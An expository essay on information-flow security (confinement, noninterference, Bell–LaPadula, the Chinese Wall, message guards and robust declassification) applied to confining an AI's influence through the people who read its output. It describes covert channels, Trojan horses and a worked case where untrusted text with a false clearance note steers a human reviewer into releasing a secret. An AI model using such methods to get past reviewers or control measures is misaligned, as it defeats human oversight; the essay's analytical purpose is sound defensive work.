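# Human readers and the confinement of AI outputs by information-flow policies

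## What an information-flow policy promises, and where the reader breaks the chain

An information-flow policy is a rule about which parts of a system may affect which others. Computer scientists worked out early versions in the 1970s for shared military and commercial machines, and engineers now apply them to AI systems that read documents and operate other software. Most policies give each piece of data a label, such as "secret" or "untrusted", and the system blocks any operation that would send the data to a destination whose label does not allow it. Because the labels and the program can both be described mathematically, researchers can sometimes prove that a program obeys its policy on every input.

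Such a proof does not easily account for a person who reads the program's output. Someone who gets a recommendation from an AI may act on it, and the action does not carry the recommendation's label. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) describes this problem for an oracle, an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. Even if the oracle is perfectly confined, "the AI can affect the world through its answers".

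### Lampson's confined service

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program, the service, on data he wants to keep private. The customer needs the service to be unable to transmit information to any program except its caller. Confinement means restricting a program in this way, so that it can affect nothing outside a stated set of destinations.

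Lampson listed the ways he could think of for a service to leak a customer's data. The service might store the data until its owner next calls it, or write them to a file that the owner can open. It might lock and unlock files in an agreed pattern, so that another program can test the locks and receive the data bit by bit. It might vary its use of the processor and the disk, so that a program running alongside detects the changes in speed. He sorted these into storage, legitimate channels and covert channels. A legitimate channel is a path that exists to carry output, such as the bill, which the service's owner must receive and whose amount could encode the customer's data. A covert channel is a path that nobody intended to carry information, such as the load that the service places on the machine.

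Lampson's safest rule, total isolation, forbids a confined program from calling any other program, and he thought it quite impractical. His more usable transitivity rule lets a confined program call an untrusted program only if that program is also confined. For legitimate and covert channels he proposed masking, under which the caller determines everything the service puts into them. For example, a customer can work out the bill in advance from the vendor's published specifications. A less demanding option, for a customer who can tolerate some leakage, is to limit the number of bits a covert channel can carry.

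None of these rules restricts the customer who calls the service, who may do anything with the result. This exemption doesn't weaken secrecy, because the data belonged to the customer to begin with. Lampson noted that a service can also harm its customer by not performing as advertised. He knew of no general technical remedy except certifying the program, and he set the problem aside, observing that the customer at least has the incorrect output as evidence for a claim.

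When the service is an AI that gives advice, the harm he set aside is the one that matters, and his remedies do not carry over to it. Masking works for a bill because the customer can compute what the bill should be, but customers ask an AI for advice because they can't compute the answer themselves. Capping the number of bits in the output also does little, since a single bit, "buy" or "hold", is enough to change a customer's order.

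### Noninterference

Lampson argued from examples. A definition came from Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, who treated a system as a machine that takes commands from users, changes its state, and shows each user some output. Take any sequence of commands w. Write purge_G(w) for the same sequence with every command from the group G deleted, and out(w, u) for what user u sees after the machine has run w. The group G does not interfere with another group G′ when, for every sequence w and every user u in G′,

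out(w, u) = out(purge_G(w), u).

The users in G′ see exactly what they would have seen if G had done nothing. In one of Goguen and Meseguer's examples, a file does not exist at the start, and the commands for creating, writing, changing or deleting it do not interfere with a certain user. That user will always get the answer that there is no such file, whatever other people have done to it.

Noninterference is a relation between runs of a system, so no single run can show whether it holds. Finkbeiner, Rabe and Sánchez (2013) note that the standard temporal logics, which engineers use to state requirements on programs, describe one run at a time and therefore cannot express it. They extended these logics so that a formula can require any two runs to produce the same output for as long as their public inputs agree. Influence on a person also can't be established from one case. If a shopkeeper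 orders stock after reading "buy", we can't tell whether the word influenced her unless we know what she would have done after reading "hold".

### Influence as an integrity problem

Most early information-flow policies were meant to protect secrets. An AI's output is often not secret, and the concern is instead what it can change. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), written for a US Air Force project and the origin of the Biba model, distinguishes the proper dissemination of information from its validity. A secrecy label records who may see an item, while an integrity label records how much the item should be trusted, and so which important variables it may affect.

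Under the secrecy rules in the MITRE report, a subject (a running program, or the user on whose behalf it runs) may read an item only if the item's level is no higher than its own, and may write only to items at its own level or above. Information can then only move upward. Strict integrity reverses both rules. A subject may read only items at least as trustworthy as itself, and may write only to items no more trustworthy than itself. Applied literally to a person who keeps important records, the integrity rule on reading forbids them to look at an untrusted AI's answer at all.

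*Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* (Askarov and Myers, 2011) uses the smallest useful set of labels, which combines public or secret with trusted or untrusted. Data that depend on two sources take the more restrictive label in each respect, so a figure computed from a trusted ledger and an untrusted message is untrusted. The paper uses "attacker knowledge" for what an attacker can learn and "attacker impact" for the attacker's influence on trusted locations. Confining an AI's influence means treating the AI as the attacker and limiting its impact.

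Purdue University's *Integrity*, a lecture on the Biba model, explains why integrity does not exactly mirror confidentiality. A subject cannot leak a secret without having read it, but it can introduce bad data without having read any. A proof that an AI's message never affected a ledger therefore doesn't show that the ledger is right, because people also make their own mistakes.

### The causal reading

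Noninterference is a claim about cause and effect, and it has a statement in those terms. Let M be the AI's message and Y some variable in the world. Noninterference from M to Y means that

P(Y | do(M = m)) is the same for every m.

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation and means setting M to the value m by hand while leaving every other mechanism unchanged. This differs from observing which messages accompany which outcomes. An AI that follows market news may send "buy" only on days when the shopkeeper would have ordered anyway. Messages and orders would then be correlated even though no message had caused an order.

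McLean, in *Security Models and Information Flow*, had earlier called the proper treatment of causes in security models "very tricky". Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014), in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, proved that the standard probabilistic form of noninterference fails exactly when the suspect inputs have a causal effect, in Pearl's sense, on the protected outputs, with the remaining inputs held at some fixed value. To see why the other inputs must be held fixed, suppose that Y is 1 when the message and a coin toss differ, and 0 when they agree. Averaged over a fair coin, Y is 1 half of the time whatever the message, so the formula above detects no effect. If the coin is held at heads, however, the message determines Y. The formula is therefore correct only when the coin is treated as chance inside the system rather than as an input that somebody else supplies.

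Tschantz and colleagues also showed that whether a system has noninterference can depend on where the analyst draws its boundary. They were studying whether Google used visitors' data to choose advertisements. If Google passes a visitor's data to an advertiser, the advertiser may change what it sends to Google, and Google may then show a different advertisement. In this case Google alone has noninterference, but Google and the advertiser together do not. Output confinement has the same difficulty, with the AI in Google's place and the reader in the advertiser's. A program can lack any internal path from M to Y while the program and its reader together have one.

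### The closure argument

The argument that a reader undoes confinement takes five steps.

1. The message M comes from an untrusted program, so M carries the label "untrusted".
2. A person reads M. The MITRE report defines observation as testing information in a way that leads the observer into one state or another, and possibly to different outputs. What the person does next may therefore depend on M, and a sound policy must label those actions "untrusted" as well.
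3. The actions change things: orders, records, letters, other people's opinions. Each of these variables takes the label in its turn.
4. Other people and programs read the changed variables, and steps 2 and 3 apply to them.
5. The policy requires that some trusted variable T should not depend on M. If any chain of readers and actions leads from M to T, the labels forbid a link in that chain, and the proof fails unless somebody grants an exception.

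Lampson's Transitivity rule requires that any untrusted program called by a confined program be confined too. When a person reads the output, that person takes the place of the called program, and nobody confines them. The labels would also have to follow the message through people's memories. For indirect threats, in which harm arrives through data that somebody else has already handled, the MITRE report calls for knowing, at each access, the ultimate source of the information and the path it took, which people rarely know about their own beliefs.

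Closure of this kind already causes trouble in software that runs without human involvement. *SPA* (2026), a paper on security for AI agents that work across many requests, describes systems in which the planner, the model that picks the next action, carries a label combined from everything it has been exposed to. These systems block any action that the label does not allow, so one untrusted web page can restrict a whole session. *APPA* (2026) observes that such agents get stuck when labels can only spread, and proposes approved ways for them to recover.

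The argument shows what a sound labelling has to mark, which may be far more than M actually affects. If a shopkeeper reads "buy" and then waters her plants, a sound policy must label the plants untrusted, even if the message had no effect on the watering. Goguen and Meseguer made this complaint about the flow analyses of their day, which took the closure of a "potentially flows" relation and left analysts with many cases that could never occur. They did not assume that interference is transitive. M can affect a reader, and the reader can affect T, without M making any difference to T.

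With a program, an analyst can often recover the lost precision by inspecting the code and finding that a certain branch ignores a certain variable. No one can inspect the shopkeeper this way. Tschantz and colleagues proved that an analyst who sees only some of a system's inputs and outputs, and cannot reset it, has no sound method for establishing either interference or noninterference, even when the system is deterministic. With enough randomised trials, an experimenter can still show with high confidence that an influence exists. Tschantz and colleagues left the detection of noninterference to future work. Noninterference is also the harder of the two to establish when the system is a human reader, because a message nobody tried may be the one that influences them.

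### A shopkeeper who follows the message three times in ten

Suppose an AI sends a shopkeeper one of two messages, "buy" or "hold". With probability 0.3 she does what the message directs. Otherwise she decides for herself and orders stock with probability 0.2. Her reliance, written ε, is 0.3. It is the probability that a reader follows the output instead of deciding independently.

After "buy", the chance of an order is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. After "hold", it is 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The difference is 0.30, which equals ε because her own habit of ordering adds the same 0.14 to both probabilities. Since the two probabilities differ, the message interferes with the order.

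Her neighbour never sees the message. With probability 0.3 he copies her, and otherwise he orders with probability 0.2, as she does. His chance of ordering is 0.3 × 0.44 + 0.14 = 0.272 if she read "buy" and 0.3 × 0.14 + 0.14 = 0.182 if she read "hold", so the gap shrinks to 0.09. It is 0.027 for someone who copies the neighbour in the same way, and about six in a million for the tenth person along the chain. The gap never reaches zero, so exact noninterference fails however long the chain is.

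An approximate version does better. Suppose the policy tolerates a gap of up to 0.05 in any one person's behaviour. The shopkeeper and her neighbour exceed that limit, and everyone further along the chain is within it. But the limit applies to each person separately, so small gaps can add up across many people. If four others copy each person, the totals are as follows.

| Steps from the message | Gap per person | People at this step | Extra orders expected after "buy" |
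|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 4 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 16 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.0081 | 64 | 0.52 |

The total effect grows at each step even as the effect on each person shrinks. This happens when each person has more than 1/ε copiers, about 3.3, and continues as long as there are new people to copy. With fewer copiers, the total shrinks too. Small effects also add up when many people read the same message. If ten shopkeepers read it and decide independently, the probability that three or more of them order is 0.89 after "buy" and 0.15 after "hold", so anyone who counted the orders could make a good guess at the message.

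Two features of this calculation matter for any proof. First, the message carried a single bit, so limiting the output's length would not have helped. Second, ε is a property of the shopkeeper. The same program has a gap of 0.05 with a sceptical reader and 0.9 with a devoted one, and inspecting the program will not reveal which reader it has. The example also keeps ε fixed, although a shopkeeper who has benefited from the advice might come to rely on it more.

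### Three ways to treat the reader

A designer who wants a proof has to put the reader somewhere, and the literature offers three places.

Goguen and Meseguer leave the human reader outside their model. They assume that everything the system gives its users passes through the output function. Users can presumably get information in other ways outside the system, they add, but they do not attempt to describe these. They also exclude breaches in which somebody infers forbidden information from permitted information. The proof is therefore exact, but only for the program up to the screen. It needs no assumptions about people because it does not cover anything they do. Any assurance about what happens beyond the screen has to come from elsewhere, as in military systems that rely on users vetted by an authority.

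A person can also be part of the policy, as an authority who may grant exceptions. Declassification is a deliberate, authorised release of labelled information to a destination that the policy would otherwise forbid. Endorsement is the integrity counterpart, an authorised decision to treat untrusted data as trusted. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) uses the same pair for today's agents, where endorsement lets lower-trust data influence protected decisions. A password check needs both operations. The program must endorse a guess from an unknown person before relying on it, and must declassify the verdict, which reveals a little about the password. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, draws policies as graphs in which a special Downgrader domain has the only arrows that lead from Top Secret down to Confidential. A person who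 reviews an AI's output and lets it through has the same role for integrity.

Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017) write in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* that once downgrading is permitted, "noninterference is lost." They use "downgrading" for both declassification and endorsement. Weaker properties still hold, but they depend on who influences the decision to release data. Askarov and Myers describe a server that publishes embargoed data once the request time has passed the embargo. If the requester supplies the request time, the requester controls when the data is released. A human reader may be in the server's position if the AI's own message has shaped the reader's judgment. Cecchetti and colleagues also treat a program's acceptance of input from an outside agent as an implicit endorsement. On that view, a system that trusts a reader's instruction has endorsed whatever led the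 reader to give it.

The human reader can also be included in the model as a downstream process, a component with stated rules or probabilities of behaviour. Goguen and Meseguer allowed for this, since they meant their approach to cover systems with manual components and even entirely manual ones. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) draws a question-answering system as a causal graph and includes an arrow from the answer to the state of the world, because people read the answer. A proof about such a model can cover what happens after a person reads the output, but it holds only for people who behave as the model describes, and someone has to supply that description.

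Designers and researchers have tried all three, for uses including classified files, voting protocols and AI advisers. Their choices bear on whether a person who legitimately reads an AI's output defeats the confinement of that output in principle, or only obliges designers to claim less for their proofs. A weaker proof might limit how much information leaks instead of showing that none does, or guarantee something about the program instead of about the world.

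## Classified and commercial records: people the proof leaves out

The Bell–LaPadula model is one of the earliest and most influential information-flow models, and its proof does not cover human readers. David Bell and Leonard La Padula developed the model at the MITRE Corporation in the early 1970s for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different clearances to share one computer safely.

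*Multilevel Security for the Integrated Software System Mail Application* (Wyatt, 1984) describes how military sites could avoid the problem and the drawbacks of doing so. A site could buy a separate computer for each classification level. It could process one level at a time and wipe the memory in between. Or it could clear every user for the highest level on the machine, treat all output as classified at that level, and have somebody review the output by hand before lowering its marking. Wyatt observed that clearing more people raised the chance of clearing somebody untrustworthy, and that people made mistakes when they reviewed output. Both observations are about how far people can be trusted, which the new model would leave to personnel officers.

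### The two rules

Rushby (1986), in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*, restated the model in the notation of finite-state machines. The machine has subjects, which act, and objects, such as files, which hold information. Security levels run from Unclassified through Confidential and Secret to Top Secret, and compartments such as "NATO" can narrow them further. The notation a ≥ b means that someone cleared for level a may have access to information at level b. Each subject u has a fixed clearance and a current level that never exceeds it. Each object n has a classification.

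The simple security property covers reading:

if u can observe n, then clearance(u) ≥ classification(n).

This rule alone leaves a gap. Suppose a captain with a Top Secret clearance opens a Secret report in a word processor that contains a Trojan horse, hidden code that does something its user never asked for. The code copies the report into an Unclassified file. Nobody has read anything above their clearance, yet anyone can now open the copy.

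Bell and La Padula added the *-property (pronounced "star property") to close the gap. It applies to every subject outside a set T of trusted subjects:

if u can observe n, then current-level(u) ≥ classification(n);
if u can alter n, then classification(n) ≥ current-level(u).

Together, the two lines mean that anything an untrusted subject can alter is classified at least as high as anything it can observe at the same time. The captain's word processor is running at Secret, so it cannot alter the Unclassified file, and the copy fails. Bell and La Padula described their aim as "protection of information containers rather than of the information itself".

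Bell and La Padula define a system as secure if every state it can reach satisfies both properties. The proof works by induction. If the first state is secure and no command can turn a secure state into an insecure one, then every later state is secure. Rushby points out that this establishes little about the rules themselves. McLean proved an essentially identical theorem for a model with the *-property reversed, so that subjects could move information only downwards. The induction works for any decidable property of states, so these properties need a separate justification. Bell and La Padula justified them by the threat of malicious programs.

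### Whether the captain is a subject

The mathematics does not determine whether a subject is a person or a program. Rushby notes that "user" and "subject" are two names for members of the same abstract set, and that the distinction matters only when somebody interprets the model. Usage varied a good deal. *A Guide to Understanding Security Modeling in Trusted Systems* (Williams 1992), the US government manual known as the Aqua Book, describes early work on access control in which subjects included both processes and users. A later Defense Department directive instead extended "user" to processes and devices acting on a user's behalf.

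Purdue University's lecture slides *The Bell LaPadula Model* give the standard view that the *-property applies to subjects, meaning running programs, but not to the people who run them. Users must be trusted not to disclose secret information outside the computer system, while programs are not trusted in this way because they may contain Trojan horses.

After reading the Secret report, the captain wants to write to her landlord, so she lowers her current level to Unclassified and restarts the word processor, which cannot open the report at that level. This is allowed, but a malicious program could exploit it by reading a Secret file, closing it, dropping to Unclassified and writing down what it had read. Every state along the way would satisfy both properties. The Purdue lecture's remedy is to fix a subject's level, or at least never let it fall below the highest level the subject has read.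 An operating system can work under that condition because it can end a program and start a fresh copy with an empty memory. The captain keeps her memory, so under the same condition one Secret report would bar her from writing an unclassified letter for the rest of her life.

So the designers let her write the letter and relied on her to keep the report's contents out of it. The proof covers what the word processor does with the files it has open, but whatever she types from memory enters the system as her own input.

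### Programs that need an exemption

Some programs can't do their jobs under the *-property. A program that restores files from a backup must read a tape holding Top Secret data and write Unclassified files in the same run. Bell and La Padula put such programs in a set, T, whose members must obey the simple security property but not the *-property. Exempting a program means making an assumption about its behaviour. Wyatt complained that the model offered "little guidance on what processes can be trusted", even though ordinary tasks such as downgrading a document depended on the exemption.

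An exempt program can also cause a leak without doing anything wrong. Rushby describes a case in which a trusted subject is copying one Secret file into another when a second subject raises the source file's classification to Top Secret and adds Top Secret material to it. The trusted subject goes on copying and so writes that material into a Secret file. The people who checked the program had reason to believe it would not abuse its exemption, but they could easily have overlooked that someone else might change the file during the copy. A rule against reclassifying files in use would prevent this leak, but the weakness is more general, because checking a subject's intentions does not reveal what other parties can do through it.

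### What a message system assumes of its users

Bell–LaPadula also fitted poorly with the documents people handled. A military message may contain paragraphs at several classifications, but in the model it is a single object with a single label. Researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory therefore wrote a security model specifically for message systems. Landwehr, Heitmeyer and McLean recall that it grew out of a military experiment with e-mail and specified security for the application instead of the operating system. The 1984 journal version contains an informal model that users could follow and a formal one for designers.

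Wyatt reprints the informal model from the laboratory's 1982 report. The model defines a user as a person and a clearance as "the degree of trust associated with a person", based on background investigations and the functions the job requires. Ten assertions state what the system must enforce. Users may not view anything classified above their clearance, on a screen or on paper. Text removed from an object keeps the object's classification. Only a user in the role of downgrader may lower a classification, and only a user in the role of releaser may send a draft message.

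The 1982 report concedes that it will "always be possible for a valid user to compromise information" that they have legitimate access to. It then lists four assumptions, to show openly how far the system's security depends on people:

1. The system security officer assigns clearances, device classifications and roles properly.
2. Users enter the correct classification when they compose, edit or reclassify information.
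3. Users address their messages, and set the access lists on whatever they create, so that only people with a valid need to know can view the contents.
4. Users take proper care of information that they extract from containers with a special mark, "Container Clearance Required".

The mark in the fourth assumption protects collections that reveal more than their parts. It can stop someone with only a Confidential clearance from reading even the Confidential paragraphs of a Top Secret message. Once a fully cleared reader moves one of those paragraphs into an unmarked file, the protection depends on that reader's discretion.

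The 1982 report treats the four assumptions as security requirements like the ten assertions, except that users have to enforce them because the software cannot. For example, when the captain copies a Secret paragraph into a new message, the software carries the label across, but if she retypes it from memory, the label is whatever she enters, and only the second assumption protects the paragraph.

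Listing these assumptions is more candid than Bell–LaPadula's treatment of the reader, because anyone certifying the system can read the list and decide whether its users deserve that much trust. The list is not evidence that they do, and by 1994 nobody had built a trustworthy implementation of the model, so the assumptions had not been tested in a working system. All four concern labels, permissions and where people put information. For output confinement, it also matters that none of them covers what a user comes to believe after reading a message, or what the user then does about it.

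### The Chinese Wall

A cleared officer who has read one Secret file may read another, but in some professions reading one file should disqualify a person from reading the next. David Brewer and Michael Nash addressed this problem in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, presented in 1989. Their example was a market analyst at a financial firm, who should not advise a company while holding inside knowledge of its competitor's plans.

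Brewer and Nash grouped files by company, and grouped competing companies into conflict-of-interest classes. An analyst may open a company's file if they have already opened that company's files, or if they have not yet opened any file in its conflict class. Opening one company's file therefore bars the analyst from the files of every other company in that class.

Suppose a firm keeps files on two oil companies, Alder and Birch, and on a bank, Cedar. Ana opens Alder's file. She may still open Cedar's, because banks and oil companies are in different classes, but the system will no longer let her open Birch's. Her colleague Ben opens Birch's file and then Cedar's, and loses access to Alder's. So a firm that advises two rival oil companies needs at least two analysts.

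Information could still get from Alder to Birch. Ana, or a program working for her, could copy something from Alder's file into Cedar's, where Ben would find it while preparing advice for Birch. Brewer and Nash blocked this with a rule on writing, which they also called a *-property. An analyst may write to a company's file only if the reading rule lets them open it and they can read no identifiable information about any other company. They may still read sanitised information, which has been altered so that nobody can tell which company it describes. Together, the two rules confine each company's identifiable information to that company's files.

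The reading rule restricts people in a way that Bell–LaPadula does not, because what Ana may read depends on what she has already read. Neither her rank nor her good character gives her access to Birch's file. Brewer and Nash did not assume that she could set Alder's plans aside while advising its rival, so they kept her from advising the rival.

The writing rule is harder to defend. Ana has now read the files of two companies, Alder and Cedar, so she may write to neither, although both are her clients and she has done nothing improper. In the 1992 paper *A Lattice Interpretation of the Chinese Wall Policy*, the computer scientist Ravi Sandhu called the model too restrictive for practical use, and said the fault was that Brewer and Nash treated users and subjects as the same thing. They used "subject" for both an analyst and any program working for the analyst, so a restriction that makes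 sense for a program, which may hide a Trojan horse, also applied to the person.

Sandhu's repair gives every label one slot per conflict class, which is either empty or holds one company's name. Once Ana has read both files, her own label is (Alder, Cedar), and no later request can change "Alder" to "Birch". But she can start one program with the label (Alder, empty), which reads and writes Alder's files, and another with the label (empty, Cedar) for the bank. A Trojan horse in one program cannot reach the other client's data. Sandhu argued that, with these labels, the Chinese Wall is another policy of the Bell–LaPadula kind, although Brewer and Nash had said that Bell–LaPadula could not represent it correctly.

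After the repair, Ana has two programs with separate memories, but she still remembers both files. If she mentions Alder's plans in a note to Cedar, the labels will not stop her. The firm trusts her discretion there, as the Air Force trusted the captain's. Sandhu's version keeps the reading rule for people, so she still cannot open Birch's file.

### From keeping a secret to being unaffected by it

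An AI's output can influence the people who read it. The obvious way to apply these models to that problem is to extend the trust placed in cleared people. If a vetted officer can be relied on with a Top Secret report, perhaps a vetted employee can be relied on with an AI's advice. Whether this works depends on what the vetting was for.

Clearance gives reason to believe that a person will keep secrets. An investigator can look into the person's debts, loyalties and past conduct, and the law can punish disclosure. A person can also decide to keep quiet, whatever the secret is. If someone does leak, a document ends up in the wrong hands, which gives an investigator something to trace.

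Influence differs in each of these respects. The captain can decide not to repeat a report, but she cannot decide that it will make no difference to her judgment. Much depends on the content, since an alarming report may sway her more than one that tells her nothing new. There is also often no event to investigate, because a single decision, like the shopkeeper's order, does not reveal whether the message influenced it.

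Military rules do not require a cleared reader to be unaffected by the secrets she reads. Her clearance depends partly on her job, and "need to know" means that she needs the information to do her work. The Air Force shows her a report so that it will change what she does, and her actions may then reveal some of its contents even if she tells nobody. Suppose she learns from a Secret report whether a bridge will close, and then sends an unclassified convoy by one of two roads. Her drivers think there is a one in ten chance of a closure. They also know that she changes the route 90% of the time when the bridge is going to close and 5% of the time otherwise. If she changes the route, the drivers can raise their estimate to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045), or two in three. Noninterference from the report to the convoy therefore fails, and no sensible commander would want it to hold, because the report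 could then have no influence on the route.

Some professions train people to resist influence. Auditors and judges have a duty to reach their own conclusions, and a firm could choose people with the same habit to read an AI's output. This gives some reason to expect a lower reliance, ε, among such readers, but no reason to expect it to be zero. An auditor who reads a correct warning about a company's accounts is supposed to follow it up, so the message should affect what the auditor does.

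A designer might instead put the reader in a set like T, as a trusted subject for integrity. This would in effect endorse whatever the reader does after reading the advice. It assumes that the reader is competent to notice bad advice and reject it, which a background check for loyalty does not test. Rushby's example of the trusted copying program applies here too. That program was sound, but another subject had caused the trouble through what it put in the file the program was reading. A conscientious reader of an AI's output is in much the same position if the AI, or someone who can tamper with it, chooses the words.

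The Chinese Wall carries over better, because it restricts what people may read instead of relying on how they will react. Suppose a company uses an AI to comment on its suppliers but does not want the AI to influence its choice of auditor. It could bar anyone who has read the AI's comments from voting on the auditor. The readers must also not repeat the comments to the voters, and vetting does help with this, since the company is again asking people only to keep a secret. The voters may still notice which suppliers the readers have dropped and draw conclusions, as the drivers did about the bridge. The rule is also useful only for decisions on which the company does not want the AI's advice, because anyone who read that advice would be barred from voting.

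## Message guards: a person who decides what is released

The captain who writes an unclassified letter after reading a Secret report judges for herself what may go into it. With a message guard, a separate reviewer makes that judgment. The guard is a computer between a secret network and a less secret one, and it shows each outgoing message to the reviewer, who passes or blocks it. The reviewer therefore has the authority to declassify.

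Sites that treated everything on a classified network as being at its highest level needed a person to decide what could be released, because even a routine note counted as Secret until someone established that it wasn't. In *Formal Models for Computer Security*, Landwehr (1981) used the term "sanitization problem" for determining when someone has removed enough from a document to lower its classification. He doubted that a completely general program for this was feasible, but he expected automated techniques for highly formatted text within a few years.

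### The ACCAT Guard

The ACCAT Guard, named after the Advanced Command and Control Architectural Testbed, dates from the late 1970s. *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) describes how it handled messages between a secret system, HIGH, and a less secret one, LOW. Messages from LOW to HIGH passed freely. Messages from HIGH to LOW appeared on the screen of a Security Watch Officer, who decided whether to declassify them and let them through.

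The designers built the Guard on KSOS, a security kernel. A security kernel is a small core of the operating system that controls every access to data, so that nobody has to trust the rest of the software. KSOS let information move only from LOW to HIGH, so it would have blocked the Guard's outgoing traffic, which went from HIGH to LOW. The designers had to send that traffic through trusted processes, which are programs exempt from the *-property.

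Rushby quotes Landwehr's observation that verifying these trusted processes had "consumed far more resources than originally planned." He thought the more basic problem was that no existing model explained how the properties proved about trusted processes combined with those proved about the kernel, so nobody knew what a proof of the whole system should establish.

Even a finished proof could have shown only that no message reached LOW until the officer released it, and that the text sent was the text on the screen. The officer still had to judge whether the text should be sent, and some leaks are hard to catch by reading one message at a time. Landwehr gives the example of a picture of the Statue of Liberty and the caption "Location of Secret Particle Beam Weapon", which could each be unclassified separately but might be top secret together. If they travel in different messages, the officer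 has to remember the picture when the caption arrives. Landwehr also notes that a program can hide information in ordinary printed output by varying the line spacing, which an officer checking the words has little reason to look at.

### A policy with one way down

H stands for the secret side, D for the reviewer's domain (the part of the system that acts for the reviewer) and L for the less secret side. If we leave out upward traffic, the guard's policy has two arrows, H ⇝ D and D ⇝ L, where ⇝ means "may affect". There is no arrow from H to L.

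Rushby's 1992 report on intransitive policies explains why a kernel like KSOS could not express this. He proved that a policy can take the form of security levels, with information moving only upward, exactly when its arrows are transitive. If levels allowed H to affect D and D to affect L, they would also allow H to affect L directly, so no assignment of levels fits the guard.

Goguen and Meseguer's definition of noninterference doesn't fit a message guard either. Their test deletes everything H did and checks whether L sees any difference, so a guard that ever releases a message from H fails it. Rushby found only one sensible reading of the policy under that definition, in which D consists of two isolated halves, one that receives from H and another that sends to L, so the reviewer could never pass anything on.

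The repair, due to Haigh and Young in the 1980s, is to delete only those of H's actions that no action of D follows. Rushby made it precise with a function called *sources*. For a sequence of actions and an observer u, it gives the set of domains whose actions may count for u:

sources(empty sequence, u) = {u}
sources(a followed by α, u) = sources(α, u) together with the domain of a, if that domain may affect some member of sources(α, u); otherwise sources(α, u).

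In practice one works backwards from the moment when u looks. An action stays if its domain is in the set once the rule has dealt with that action, and goes otherwise. Write ipurge(w, u) for what remains of the sequence w. The system is secure when, for every w and u,

out(w, u) = out(ipurge(w, u), u).

Suppose H writes a message (h₁), D releases it (d), H writes another message (h₂), and L then looks at its mailbox.

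| Action, last first | May its domain affect a member of the set? | Set afterwards | Keep the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₂ | No, H may not affect L | {L} | No |
| d | Yes, D may affect L | {L, D} | Yes |
| h₁ | Yes, H may affect D | {L, D, H} | Yes |

L must therefore see the same thing after h₁, d, h₂ as after h₁, d. A machine that posted the second message straight into L's mailbox would violate this requirement. In this sense, D is the only path from H to L.

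Not every possible sequence of actions can be checked, so Rushby proved an "unwinding theorem" that reduces the task to checking single actions, and had a computer check the proof. Each domain has a view, which is the part of the machine's state that it can observe. A system is secure if it meets three conditions. First, the output of an action depends only on the view of the domain that performs it. Second, an action does not change a domain's view if the acting domain may not affect that domain. Third, any change that an action makes to a domain's view depends only on what that domain and the acting domain could already observe.

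### What the theorem leaves to the reviewer

Rushby's example shows how little this restricts D. There are two secret parties, U and V. U can set its register u to 1, and V can set its register v to 2. An intermediary, W, can write the sum u + v to a register x that an outsider, X, can read. All three registers start at zero. U and V may affect W, and W may affect X, but U and V may not affect X directly.

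If U acts and then W acts, the outsider reads 1 whether or not V acts afterwards. The system satisfies the policy. In an insecure variant, X's action outputs u + v directly, so the outsider reads 3 after the same sequence with V's action and 1 without it.

But even in the secure version, the outsider learns everything about the secret actions once W has acted. The value of x is then 0, 1, 2 or 3, and each value corresponds to one combination of secret actions, with 3 meaning that both U and V have acted. The theorem still holds, as it would if W wrote 0 every time. Rushby drew a similar picture for an encryption device whose messages may leave only through certain components, and added in a footnote that "It is a separate problem to specify what those components must do."

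Intransitive noninterference is also loose in that it lets a channel forward information without knowing what it is, as Zhang (2010) points out in *Unwinding Conditional Noninterference*. Suppose H writes two messages, the officer reads and approves the first, and the machine sends both. Working backwards, the test keeps D's action and both of H's, so it deletes nothing and the machine passes.

The unwinding theorem's conditions are stricter, since they stop D's action from passing on anything outside D's view. They don't protect the second message if it is already in D's queue, because D's view includes everything the software may read for the officer, even messages the officer hasn't opened. A real guard therefore also needs a proof that it sends only what was on the screen.

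This definition also counts any action of D as a release. If H writes a message and the officer then opens a help page, the message may reach L. Zhang fixes this by attaching the policy to sets of actions instead of whole domains, so that only a chosen subset of D's actions can release information.

### Who can steer the release

The arrows don't determine what the reviewer releases, so a designer needs a further condition on the reviewer's choices. *Robust Declassification* (Zdancewic and Myers, 2001) proposes that an attacker who can tamper with a system should learn no more from it than one who only watches.

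Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, carry the idea over to a small programming language. One of their examples has this shape:

if x then y := declassify(z)

Here z is secret and anyone can read y. In a guard, x would be the reviewer's verdict, z the message, and y the copy that reaches LOW. An attacker who can change x controls whether the secret gets out, and one who can change z controls what gets out, perhaps by having another secret copied into it. The release is robust only if the attacker can change neither x nor z.

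To state the condition generally, let O(s, a) be what the attacker sees when the secret is s and the attacker's own contribution is a. Leaving aside programs that never finish, the release is robust when, for all secrets s₁ and s₂ and all contributions a and a′,

if O(s₁, a) = O(s₂, a), then O(s₁, a′) = O(s₂, a′).

If one contribution reveals no difference between two secrets, no other contribution may reveal a difference between them. This condition compares four runs of a system, one for each combination of secret and contribution, while noninterference compares two.

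Suppose a human reviewer replaces x. A program on HIGH takes one line from a trusted road report, either "bridge closes Friday" or "bridge stays open", and surrounds it with text from an untrusted supplier. The supplier can't read the road report but has an accomplice on LOW. The reviewer blocks anything that mentions the bridge, unless the surrounding text states that the security officer has already cleared it.

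| Supplier's text | Accomplice sees if the bridge will close | Accomplice sees if it stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Plain greeting | Nothing | Nothing |
| Greeting and false note of clearance | "bridge closes Friday" | "bridge stays open" |

The plain greeting reveals no difference between the two secrets, so the condition requires that no other text reveal one. The false note does reveal a difference, so the release is not robust.

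A more careful reviewer wouldn't fall for that note, but the condition covers every text the supplier could write. A proof would have to show that none of them changes the verdict in a way that reveals a secret. It can't do this by showing that the verdict doesn't depend on the text, because the reviewer decides by reading the text.

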